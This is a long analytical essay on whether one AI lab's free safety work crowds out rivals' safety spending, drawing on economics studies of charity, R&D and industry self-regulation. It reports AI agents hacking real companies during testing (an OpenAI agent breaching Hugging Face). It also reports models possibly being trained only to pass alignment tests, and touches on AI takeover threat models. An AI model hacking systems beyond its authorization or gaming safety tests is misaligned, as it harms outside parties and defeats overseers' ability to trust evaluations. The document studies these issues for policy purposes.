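Labs release one model after another, so a provider might refuse help once to teach a laggard to do its own work. According to ProMarket, Buchanan favored such long-term thinking but thought people had become too "soft" to accept the short-term pain. In the first table, the provider loses 30 once by refusing. If the laggard then does its share, the provider gains 3 in every later round and breaks even after 10 of them.

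That calculation assumes that the labs can recover from a failure. If one disaster ends everything, refusing to help once raises the risk of disaster in that round from 8 percent to 40 percent, then lowers it from 8 percent to 5 percent in each later round. The provider's overall chance of survival needs 14 later rounds to catch up with what it would have been with continued help, and by then it is only about 29 percent. Refusal could work for failures such as embarrassing chatbot answers, but it is a very bad gamble when the failure could be a catastrophe.

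According to Sescon, the most common proposals are to announce strict conditions for help in advance and to hand the decision to someone with instructions to enforce them. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma* gives the example of an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s and used private rules to ease the dilemma. But refusing relief to a family didn't put the association in danger. If labs gave a similar body control over safety tools, it would be under great pressure to break its rules as soon as a rival's model looked dangerous.

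A limit on the amount of help is easier to keep than a threat to give none. In Sescon's example, a farming family works four hours and still doesn't have enough to eat. If a donor gives just enough food to cover the shortfall, the family keeps working four hours, but if the donor gives more, the family might cut back to two. A provider could decide in advance to publish research methods but never build finished safeguards for other labs' models. A laggard would then have to build its own, and it couldn't expect the provider to give way in a crisis, because the provider would have none to hand over.

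Sescon also argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's effort. If the same family has spare land and the donor provides a tractor and training, the family works eight hours instead of four. *Transmuting Samaritan's Dilemmas in Irrigation Aid* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion about irrigation projects. Aid can discourage local effort, but if the incentives favor joint investment by donors and local people, the dilemma can become a game in which both gain by contributing.

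## Outside pressure: reputational cover and missing warning signs

A laggard that expects no help from other labs may still do safety work because customers, staff, investors and governments push it to. A provider's free safety work can weaken this pressure even if it replaces none of the work the laggard had planned.

Free safety work can reduce outside pressure on rival developers by giving them *reputational cover*, which is credit for safety that comes from work they did not do or pay for. If outsiders think a developer is already careful, they won't push it to do more. Free safety work can also prevent small accidents that would have alarmed the public and led to more safety spending or new laws.

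### How a laggard gets credit for other labs' work

Suppose a provider publishes a test of whether a model helps people make weapons, and also spends months studying each failure and retraining its own model. A laggard downloads the test, runs it once just before release, announces that its model passed, and joins the industry group that maintains the test. A hospital choosing between the two labs asks whether they test for dangerous behavior and belong to a recognized safety group, and both can truthfully say yes. The hospital can't see that the provider has sixty people working on the problem and the laggard has two, so it buys the laggard's model, which is cheaper. Without the free test, the laggard would have had to build its own or admit that it had none.

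Reputational cover works only on people who can't see inside the lab. The laggard's own researchers know how few of them work on safety, so cover is less likely to fool staff than customers or governments. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

People who can't observe one member of a group well will judge that member partly by the others. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) models how people decide whether to trust someone from an incomplete record of that person's behavior and from how the person's group has behaved. The record has to be partial, because the group's reputation wouldn't matter to outsiders who saw everything, and members would have no reason to protect it if outsiders saw nothing.

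A simple calculation shows how a shared reputation could lead to crowding out. Three labs sell to customers who score each lab's safety. A lab's own safety work has a weight of v in its score, and the average for all three labs has a weight of 1 − v. If the laggard does x units of work and the other two labs do S units between them, the laggard's score is

v·x + (1 − v)·(x + S)/3.

Customers buy only from labs that score at least 10, and the laggard does just enough to reach that. The other labs' total, S, starts at 28 units and rises to 36 when one of them publishes 8 more.

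| Weight on a lab's own work (v) | Laggard's work before | Laggard's work after | Crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A lab that lags on safety can do less itself even if it never uses a rival's free safety work, because that work makes the whole industry look more careful. This effect is weaker the more clearly customers can see each lab's own safety work.

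In Tirole's model, however, a good group reputation can make members behave better. A clean record helps a member only if people are willing to trust someone who has one. If everyone assumes the whole group is corrupt, members gain little from honesty, and new members have no reason to be honest either. Similarly, if the public thought all AI labs were reckless, a lab would gain little from being careful, so a provider that improved the industry's reputation could give its rivals a reputation worth protecting. But this requires a real chance that outsiders will catch a careless lab.

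### The chemical industry's shared reputation

American chemical companies faced this problem in the 1980s. A leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a program every member had to adopt.

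The program had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for cutting pollution and assessed its own progress. The program didn't require an outside check, and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared program members with other chemical companies, using pollution reports that the government requires. Their data covered about 1,500 companies and 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of product. The sample included 130 program members in 1990.

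Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members of the program. From 1990 on, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their type of business. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that the program hadn't made members improve *faster* than non-members. Later research on individual plants also found no benefit, and in several calculations members' plants became 7 to 9 percent more polluting relative to other plants.

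King and Lenox suggest that the program acted as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have used those differences to tell which companies were serious. The program made its members look alike and gave them something to cite after an accident. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because members may, for instance, have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more accurately.

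Non-members, meanwhile, improved faster after the program began. One possible reason, according to King and Lenox, is that the program drew the attention of customers and campaigners to companies outside it. A shared AI safety program could likewise reduce the pressure on laggards that join and increase it on those that don't.

The nuclear power industry's program had stronger enforcement. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also began as self-regulation, but it twice passed its assessments of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research crediting the institute with a large reduction in the risk of accidents.

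The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, as Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. A careful provider might therefore prefer that a laggard join its safety group and improve a little rather than stay outside, even if the laggard gets too much credit.

### Safetywashing

A laggard can also gain credit from a free test if the test measures something the laggard was going to improve anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, so a company could report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. The paper called presenting capability gains as safety gains *safetywashing*, and recommended safety tests whose scores don't simply rise with general ability.

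The models in that research are long out of date, but good scores are still hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is difficult to tell whether companies' training has only taught their models to do well on alignment tests. A provider that publishes its test questions makes such training easier for a laggard. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organization METR, adds that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove.

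### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company could see things that its customers can't. In September 2026 the heads of five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for evaluators from outside organizations to work this way. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's most trusted employees, control over their own reports, and funding that would continue even if their findings embarrassed the company.

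Without such conditions, letting evaluators in can become another form of cover. A company gets credit when it announces the arrangement, before the evaluators have found anything. The public may then take their presence as proof that its models are safe, although they may have seen only part of the work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests can't catch dangerous behavior that occurs during development.

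Evaluators may also hold back criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's independence rules overlook evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies and any job offers they are considering. Bak-Coleman adds that the rules can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a company won't invite it back.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes a more basic objection. It argues that these regimes let companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, so the public has to prove danger when companies should have to prove safety. The essay quotes Britain's AI Security Institute, which says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. The objection is strongest where a company treats the lack of a bad result as permission to release a model. It is weaker against evaluations in general, because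 finding some dangers is better than finding none.

Finding a danger doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record. The researchers counted a response only if the company described it publicly and linked it to the finding, so companies may have quietly fixed some of the problems. But when fixes aren't public, customers can't tell which companies to reward for making them and which to penalize for skipping them.

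### When a common test makes a laggard look worse

A free test can also remove a lab's reputational cover. Suppose three labs would score 90, 70 and 40 on it. Customers who see no scores assume that every lab is average, at about 67, so the best lab gains by publishing its 90. Customers then assume that the other two average 55, so the second lab publishes its 70. The third lab stays silent, and customers can infer that it scored worst. This gives it a reason to spend more on safety that it didn't have when each lab could choose its own test and report only good results.

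This depends on customers noticing the silence, on the test being hard to cheat, and on how labs report the results. If the test had a pass mark of 40 and labs reported only whether they passed, all three would look the same, and the laggard would have no reason to improve.

Outsiders can also compare labs without waiting for them to publish scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades AI companies from A+ to F in areas such as risk assessment and governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied 65 criteria to the safety policies of twelve companies. A poor public grade is embarrassing, so these comparisons could lead companies to do more safety work. But when the grade is for a written policy, a lagging company can also raise it by writing a better policy, whether or not it follows that policy.

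A visible leader can put pressure on competitors even without a test. After Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. If that is right, Anthropic's pledge led OpenAI to do more than it was forced to, but OpenAI could match the pledge in public at once and deliver less later.

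### Safety work that prevents warnings

Companies, governments and voters tend to take AI risks more seriously after a visible failure. According to an argument from September 2026, safety work that prevents such failures therefore also prevents some of the response they would have prompted. The argument applies even to work that no company would have done for commercial reasons.

Suppose the industry would have 20 visible incidents a year with no safety work, and each unit of safety work prevents half an incident. Labs spend 4 units whatever happens, plus 1 for every incident in the past year. Their spending settles at 16 units, with 12 incidents a year. If a provider then gives 6 units every year, incidents fall to 10 a year and labs reduce their spending to 14 in response. Labs have cut 2 units in response to the 6 provided, so the crowd-out rate is one third, and total safety work rises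 from 16 to 20.

In this model, the loss of warning signs can't cancel the whole benefit of the free safety work once spending has settled. Labs spend less only if incidents fall, and incidents fall only if total safety work has gone up.

The gift can backfire, however, if it prevents small failures but not large ones. Suppose the labs' own safety work reduces both embarrassing incidents and the risk of catastrophe, but the gift is a filter that only stops chatbots from giving obviously harmful answers. Labs still cut their own spending from 16 to 14 because they see fewer incidents, so the work that protects against catastrophe also falls from 16 to 14.

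Preventing a warning could also do more harm if the warning would have led to a lasting change, such as a law. According to this argument, the harm matters most while AI systems are too weak to take control from people, because society can recover from their failures and learn from them. Once systems are strong enough, a failure might be the takeover itself, and work that contains them becomes essential. The argument also does not apply to research that has little effect on the number of incidents today, such as work on controlling much more capable systems.

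Even on this view, ordinary safety work would do only slight harm. Without the free work, labs might respond to early, minor incidents by doing work that prevents more serious ones, so the major warning might never come anyway.

Some safety work also produces warnings. A free test can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it, and a monitoring tool can record an attempted break-in that nobody would otherwise have noticed. But the Belfer Center's results suggest that a reported finding may not be enough to make a company act.

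### What changed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused model testing for two weeks and was investing more in AI systems that monitor its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By late September Anthropic had also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety, as Cotra notes.

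The incident wasn't the only cause of the pause, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a visible failure leads to more safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's own policy called for a pause at that level, so the company might have paused without the incident. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it has an interest in making the pause look planned, so the statement doesn't rule out that the incident had a large effect.

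OpenAI also had smaller warnings before the attack, and it later acknowledged that some of them could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The warnings were visible inside the company but didn't prompt the response that followed the attack. So a gift that prevents only minor, private failures may not prevent much of a response. Preventing public failures could matter more, because they can also affect other companies. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

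### Delaying failure until systems are more powerful

An early failure might be better than a late one even if nobody learns from it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI development to a climb that is bound to end in a fall. Chalk improves the climber's grip, so she falls from higher up and lands harder. They assume that a serious AI failure is certain, that failures of more powerful systems can be expected to do more harm, and that safety measures delay the first failure. If all of this is true, a free tool that delays a laggard's first serious failure by a few years increases the expected harm.

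Suppose a system's power grows by 1 each year, and a failure does damage equal to the square of its power. A failure in year 3 does 9 units of damage. If a safety tool delays the failure to year 5, the damage is 25. But if the tool might prevent the failure altogether, it reduces the expected damage as long as the chance of that is above 64 percent. Whether the tool helps therefore depends on how likely it is to prevent the failure and how quickly the damage grows. If the system could already destroy everything in year 3, delaying the failure to year 5 adds no damage and gains two years.

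Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up with the danger, because safety measures always depend on fallible people and equipment, and because near-perfect safety requires great precision while causing damage requires hardly any. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a catastrophic one is certain. Even a tool that doesn't prevent the first failure can make later ones less likely or less harmful.

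If the argument were right, a provider would have to stop using such tools on its own systems as well as stop giving them away. The argument also fits poorly with the hope that small failures will serve as warnings. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objection that a mild failure may teach people too little, whereas a more serious one would force them to change. They reply that delay would make each later failure worse too. But if the objection is right, allowing an early failure might do harm without making anyone more careful.

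### Who pays for a warning

The people harmed by a failure often have no say in how much safety work the lab does. In July, for example, OpenAI's agent attacked another company. A provider that withheld a safety tool in the hope that a failure would serve as a useful warning would be exposing outsiders to the harm.

Suppose withholding a tool leads to ten more incidents, each causing outsiders a loss of 1. The incidents also create a 10 percent chance of a law that would prevent losses of 150. The law's expected benefit is 15, which is more than the loss of 10 from the incidents. But the provider can't ensure that every incident stays minor. If each one has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a disaster with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss rises by 50, and withholding the tool is clearly a mistake.

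The benefit is also uncertain, because a serious accident doesn't always lead to lasting safety work. After Bhopal, the American chemical industry set up a program whose members cleaned up no faster than other companies. The whole industry still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period King and Lenox studied, so pressure on companies may have achieved more than the program did. In Tirole's model of corruption, people go back to their old behavior once a brief crackdown ends.

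It is too early to know whether the Hugging Face incident will have a more lasting effect. A two-week pause delays a model, but it doesn't commit a company to a larger safety budget next year, and the White House accord has no penalties for a company that cuts its safety spending. People who want warnings to lead to regulation therefore also recommend funding policy advocates, who can explain an incident to politicians and have a law ready to propose while the public is still alarmed.

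## How much crowding out has been measured in other fields

The models of AI labs give crowd-out rates from −1 to 3, depending on the assumptions made about the rival. Economists have measured the rate in charity and research spending, and have looked for similar behavior in military alliances. Their estimates also vary widely, partly because some methods give misleading results and partly because people behave differently in different settings.

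### Giving in the laboratory

Experiments can supply the missing baseline because researchers can run the same game with and without a gift. *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni 1993) did this with 108 economics students in groups of three. In each round, every student had seven tokens and decided how many to put into a shared fund that paid all three players. If each student looked only after their own earnings, they would each put in three tokens and earn 61 cents, whereas they would each earn $1.09 if all three put in six.

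Other students played the same game with a tax. Two of each player's tokens went into the fund automatically, and the player could add up to five more. Students who cared only about their earnings would add one token, bringing their total to three, the same as without the tax. The untaxed students put in 2.78 tokens on average, and the taxed students put in 3.35, including the tax. The two-token tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, a crowd-out rate of about 0.72. The rate was 0.84 in the last round that each group played together, when players no longer had a reason to build goodwill with their partners.

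The design of the game probably makes the overall rate too low. Taxed players couldn't put in fewer than two tokens, but 16 percent of choices in the untaxed game were zero or one. Raising those choices to two would have lifted the untaxed average by about 0.25, nearly half of the 0.57 difference between the two games. Without this effect, which is the corner from the substitution model, the rate would be about 0.84. The effect doesn't explain the whole difference, because taxed players also put in four or more tokens more often, 39 percent of the time against 26 percent. Andreoni suggests this may be because people are more willing to be generous when they know that others have to give something.

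Later experiments found crowding-out rates closer to 1. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment with two tax levels and new groups in every round, and closely examines the corner, where people give nothing voluntarily. Two of its three comparisons were consistent with full crowding out, but the one most like Andreoni's was not.

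*Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined earlier estimates and found that, across many experiments, a dollar of government support reduces giving by 64 cents on average. *Crowding-out or crowding-in* (de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking) puts the margin of error at 6 cents either way.

Free safety work from another lab should displace less spending than these taxes do, because the rival doesn't pay for it. In the substitution model, this lowers the crowding-out rate from 1 to 0.8 for a rival that spends a fifth of any extra money on safety. Subtracting the same fifth from the experimental average gives about 0.44. The same adjustment gives 0.62 for a laggard that would spend only 2 percent of extra money on safety, and that rate holds until its safety spending reaches zero.

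The government in these games is also an outsider, whereas a provider is one of the players. Andreoni describes an experiment by David Brookshire and colleagues that gave one player an unusually large share of the benefits. That player contributed more, which could "seed" contributions from others. A provider that cares more about safety than its rivals is in a similar position. However, Gächter and colleagues found that players who valued the public good less gave almost nothing after a generous partner had gone first, so a provider can't count on its rivals to contribute too.

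### Grants to real charities

Crowding out is much harder to measure outside the laboratory because governments don't hand out grants at random. Andreoni notes that early studies of American donations estimated the rate at only 0.05 to 0.28. But grants and donations can rise together for the same reason, as in the Red Cross example, and this can hide crowding out.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, tried to get around this problem. They used the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly social service providers, from 1985 to 2002. A simple comparison showed almost no crowding out. They then looked only at changes in grants that they could predict from the seniority of each state's members of Congress. Seniority affects how much government money charities receive but shouldn't affect how popular the charities are. By this measure, each dollar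 of grants reduced donations by 76 cents.

Donations fell because charities cut their fundraising, not because donors reacted to the grants themselves. For each dollar of grants, a charity spent 14 cents less on fundraising. A dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so the cut cost the charity about 80 cents in donations. Donations actually fell by about 76 cents, so they would have risen by about 4 cents if the charity had kept fundraising as before. After counting the 14 cents it saved, the charity had about 38 cents more to spend on its work for every dollar it was granted.

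The 76-cent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 18 cents to $1.33. It also depends on which charities are in the sample. Leaving out one type at a time gives figures between 55 and 77 cents, while adding environmental or youth charities raises the figure to about $1.25. The link with Congress is odd, because charities received smaller grants when their state's representatives had more seniority. Andreoni and Payne suggest that senior politicians may steer money into programs that don't go through charities. If those programs also affect how much people donate, the estimate is wrong.

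The fundraising result suggests how crowding out could happen inside an AI company even if its executives pay no attention to other labs' safety work. Charity managers tend to see fundraising as a necessary evil, so they do less of it when a grant arrives. The head of a safety team may feel the same about arguing for a bigger budget. If a free tool saves the team some work, the head might ask for six new staff instead of ten. The executives would approve the request without knowing that the tool had affected it.

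Two studies of lotteries don't rely on Congress. One, described by IZA World of Labor, followed 5,000 British charities that applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. It compared the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision, and found no crowding out. Medium-sized charities raised a little more from other sources after winning a grant. The lottery didn't choose the winners at random, but the two groups' incomes had followed similar trends before the decision.

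The other study found that using lottery revenue to pay for education reduced education-related donations in American states by 8 percent. That figure is the fall in donations, not the crowd-out rate, which is the fall divided by the amount the lottery supplied. If people had been giving $100 and the lottery supplied $50, a fall of $8 would be a rate of 0.16. Part of the fall came from states that advertised what the lottery was paying for. People may therefore cut back more when they know about a gift, and AI labs usually announce theirs.

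Donors may also move their money to another cause instead of keeping it. A study of 19 countries, also described by IZA World of Labor, found that where governments spent more on core welfare services, people gave more to other fields. This is only a correlation, but it resembles the best outcome for the lab giving away safety work. In that outcome, a rival that no longer needs to build a testing tool moves its engineers to a different safety problem. A researcher who looked only at the rival's spending on testing would see crowding out, even though its total safety spending had not changed.

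### Why laboratory and field estimates disagree

De Wit and Bekkers found that a dollar of government support reduces donations by 64 cents in experiments but is associated with a 6-cent rise in other studies. About two thirds of the estimates they collected pointed to crowding out and one third to crowding in.

The figure of 6 cents is probably misleading. Andreoni and Payne's estimate rose from almost nothing to 76 cents when they accounted for popular causes attracting both government grants and private donations. The estimate in an earlier study by Payne rose from zero to about 50 cents for the same reason. The British lottery study suggests that better methods don't always produce higher estimates of crowding out, but they do seem to close part of the gap.

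The rest of the gap may be real. De Wit and colleagues point out that experiments involve only a few donors, who can all see exactly how much the government has taken and given. Most real donors have little idea how much government money a charity receives, so they can hardly respond to it. Andreoni adds that lab experiments remove many of the other reasons for giving, such as sympathy for a cause or pressure from friends.

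In most of these respects, AI labs are more like the players in the experiments. There are few labs, they follow one another's research, and a lab that publishes a safety tool wants people to notice. Labs also employ people to decide what to build and what to download. Unlike the players, however, labs get private returns from their own safety work, which should reduce crowding out.

### Government money for company research

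Companies' research spending is in one respect a closer comparison than charity, because companies in the same industry often try to put one another out of business and charities usually don't. Governments pay companies to do research, and economists have asked since the 1950s whether the companies then spend less of their own money on it.

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results, 11 of which reported that public funding led to a net fall in private spending. The fall appeared in 9 of the 19 sets of results for firms or parts of firms, but in only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

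Industry studies may find less crowding out because they include effects on other companies. If public money helps one company make a discovery, its competitors may do more research to build on it, and a study of the first company alone would miss this. But industry studies are also more likely to understate crowding out, because a scientific breakthrough can attract public and private money at the same time, as a natural disaster does for charities.

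Higher pay for researchers can also look like crowding in. David and colleagues cite a study by Austan Goolsbee that found government research spending raises the pay of scientists and engineers. If their pay rises by 10 percent and a company's research budget rises by 5 percent, the company is spending more but doing about 5 percent less research. Something similar could happen in AI safety, where a provider has to hire from the same small group of people as its rivals.

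David and colleagues describe two ways that public money can replace a company's own research spending. A company that hopes to win a government contract may do research at its own expense to prepare, and a research contract can end up paying for that work. Officials who want their programs to look successful may also choose projects with good commercial prospects, which companies would have paid for anyway. An AI lab that chooses which safety work to give away by how many rivals will download it could make the same mistake, giving them work they would have paid for themselves.

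The 11 out of 33 can't be read as odds of one in three, because the studies cover different countries, decades and kinds of funding, and David and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a simple count. Even studies of similar data disagree. One study of the United States found that each dollar of public research led companies to spend an extra 27 cents. Another found no effect after allowing for government purchases of products that take a lot of research to develop.

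More recent work better separates cause from coincidence. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studies military research, because governments change their military budgets mostly for reasons that have little to do with business, such as wars and terrorist attacks. When a country's military research budget rises, some industries get much more of the increase than others; aerospace, for example, gets much more than textiles. Moretti and colleagues used this difference to predict how much public research money each industry would receive, then checked what happened to private research spending. Their data covered 26 industries in the world's richer countries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015.

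Moretti and colleagues found crowding in. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, private research rose by 5 to 6 percent. The dollar effect depends on how much each side was already spending. Suppose the government spends 100 on research in an industry and companies spend 200. An extra 10 from the government would then lead to about 10 more from companies, a crowd-out rate of about −1. If companies were spending only 50, they would add 2.6, a rate of −0.26. Moretti and colleagues estimate that $3.0 billion of military research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of extra private research. That is a rate of −0.64, coincidentally the same size as the average in the giving experiments but in the opposite direction.

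Moretti and colleagues give several possible reasons. Public money may pay for a laboratory that a company can also use for its own projects, or help a company that can't borrow enough. What the company learns may also help others in the industry. Only the last reason applies well to free safety work, because a provider gives its rivals knowledge and tools, not money, and the largest AI developers have little trouble raising money.

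The method assumes that changes in military budgets affect private research only through public research money. But a country that pays for more military research may also buy more weapons, which would give companies another reason to do research. And because the study measures spending, some of the rise could reflect higher pay for researchers rather than more research.

A larger problem for the comparison is that companies do research mainly to make money, so they will want to do more of it when a discovery makes further research more profitable. In AI, the equivalent would be a safety finding that also helped labs build better products. Rivals might well respond by spending more on research, but much of the increase could go into capabilities.

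### Research that anyone can use

A published safety finding is more like university research, which any company can read, than like a government contract. In one of the studies that David and colleagues review, Andrew Toole looked at how American drug companies responded to publicly funded basic research done outside the industry. He divided public and private spending into seven areas of medicine and followed them for fifteen years. A 10 percent increase in the accumulated stock of public research in an area led companies to spend about 5 percent more there.

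Drug companies are rivals and the research is free to all of them, so this is in some ways the closest match to AI labs. But the companies took six to eight years to respond. AI labs release models much more often than that, so a response this slow would come too late for many generations of models. Basic medical research also gives drug companies starting points for products they must then pay to develop, whereas a finished safety tool leaves its users much less to do.

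In another study in the review, James Adams surveyed 208 industrial laboratories. When there was more publicly funded university research, companies spent more on learning about it, but their total spending on learning from outside research did not rise. Absorptive capacity may therefore do less to raise total spending than it seems, because a company can move people from studying one source of knowledge to another. A rival could likewise ask its existing safety researchers to study a free method without hiring anybody.

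Moretti and colleagues also found effects on companies abroad. When the United States paid for more research in its chemical industry, private research rose in the German chemical industry too. The German companies hadn't received the money, so their response is closer to a rival lab's than the response of the American companies that had. The German companies may have been building on knowledge that spread across the border or racing to keep up with stronger American competitors, and the difference matters a great deal for AI labs.

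Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated two effects that one company's research has on others. The research gives useful knowledge to companies working on similar technology, and it takes customers from companies selling similar products. They used changes in American tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others, to find out what the research itself caused.

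The benefit from shared knowledge was much larger than the loss of business. Research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. Smaller firms' research benefited others less, because those firms tend to work in technological niches. If AI safety is similar, a large lab's work on general methods may be especially valuable to its rivals.

This shows that rivals can gain a great deal from knowledge that one of them produces, even when they compete for the same customers. It doesn't measure the crowd-out rate, because a company that benefits from another's research may respond by doing more research or less. The gain is also measured in money, and a free safety method that helped a lagging lab sell more could also speed up its AI development.

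### Military alliances

When one country's forces deter an attack on a military alliance, all its allies benefit. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser predicted that small members would therefore leave much of the cost of defence to large ones. They found that NATO countries with larger economies did tend to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

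The substitution model produces the same pattern. Suppose two allies both put a weight of 0.2 on their total defence, and one has an income of 100 and the other 90. The larger spends 15.6 on defence and the smaller 5.6, or about 16 percent of income against 6 percent. This suggests that a lab only slightly smaller than the leader could do much less safety work, even if it cares just as much about safety.

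But the NATO pattern doesn't measure how much one country's spending crowds out another's. Large countries may spend more because they have interests outside the alliance, and comparing countries at one time can't show what any of them would do if an ally spent more. Comparing the same countries over time can hide crowding out, because allies often face the same threats. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most NATO members increased their military budgets together. A simple comparison would make that look like crowding in, although the countries were mainly responding to Russia.

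### Which estimate is the best guide to AI labs

The table compares each setting with competing AI labs. In the labs' case, the recipients are rivals, they all share the good, and the money it frees can make the danger worse. A negative rate means crowding in.

| Setting | Measured crowd-out rate | Are the recipients rivals? | Is the good shared or private? | Can freed money raise the danger? | Likeness to AI labs |
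|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory games | 0.64 on average | No, but each gains if others pay | Shared | No | Medium |
| Grants to charities | 0.76 in Andreoni and Payne; about 0 in the British lottery study | Only for donations | Grants are private; the public shares some of the benefits | No | Low |
| Military research money | −0.64 in American aerospace | Often | Money is private; some knowledge spreads | Possibly, through new weapons | Low |
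| Public medical research | Negative; 10 percent more research brings about 5 percent more private spending | Yes | Shared | Rarely | Medium |
| Research by competing firms | None; the study measures benefits | Yes | Partly shared | Depends on the product | Medium |
| Military alliances | None; smaller members spend a smaller share of income | No | Mostly shared | Not usually | Medium |

The average of 0.64 from the laboratory games is the best guide for a finished safety tool, because there are few players, they know about the gift, and it does the same job as their own contributions. Subtracting 0.2 because the rival receives a gift instead of paying a tax gives 0.44, while correcting Andreoni's result for players who could not cut their contributions below zero gives 0.84. This range implies that if a provider gives 10, the rival cuts its own safety spending by 4.4 to 8.4, freeing that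 money for other uses, and total safety spending rises by 1.6 to 5.6.

This range applies to one rival that was already paying for similar work. It doesn't apply to a laggard that was spending nothing on such work, or to several rivals that were each going to build the same tool. The players in the games were also students playing for a few dollars, and none of them gained by beating the others. The range is a reasonable starting point for a particular gift, but it is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

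For basic research, Toole's drug-company study is the better guide. It suggests that rivals may not cut their spending at all, and might eventually spend more. I would trust it only for the direction of the effect, and only for research that companies can profit from continuing.

None of these estimates covers what happens when a rival uses the money it saves to make the shared danger worse. A donor who gives less to a food bank may buy a television instead, which doesn't worsen hunger, whereas an AI lab that spends less on safety can use the money to build a more capable model. The seat-belt studies come closer, but they tracked how carefully people drove, not how they used money they had saved.

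## What AI developers' records show

Nobody has measured a crowd-out rate for AI developers, because the leading ones don't publish what they spend on safety. They do publish *model cards*, which describe how they tested a new model, and *safety frameworks*, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. These documents can show which developers use whose free safety work, but not what those developers would have done without it.

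### Free tools and their users

Anthropic released a free testing program called Petri in October 2025. It uses one AI model to put the model under test through a simulated scenario and another to score the transcript for behavior such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models will sabotage AI research.

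At least two competitors also use Petri. One is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now also does business as SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) describes an internal audit tool "built off of Petri 2.0". Anthropic had introduced that version, with 70 new scenarios, in January (*Petri 2.0*, 2026).

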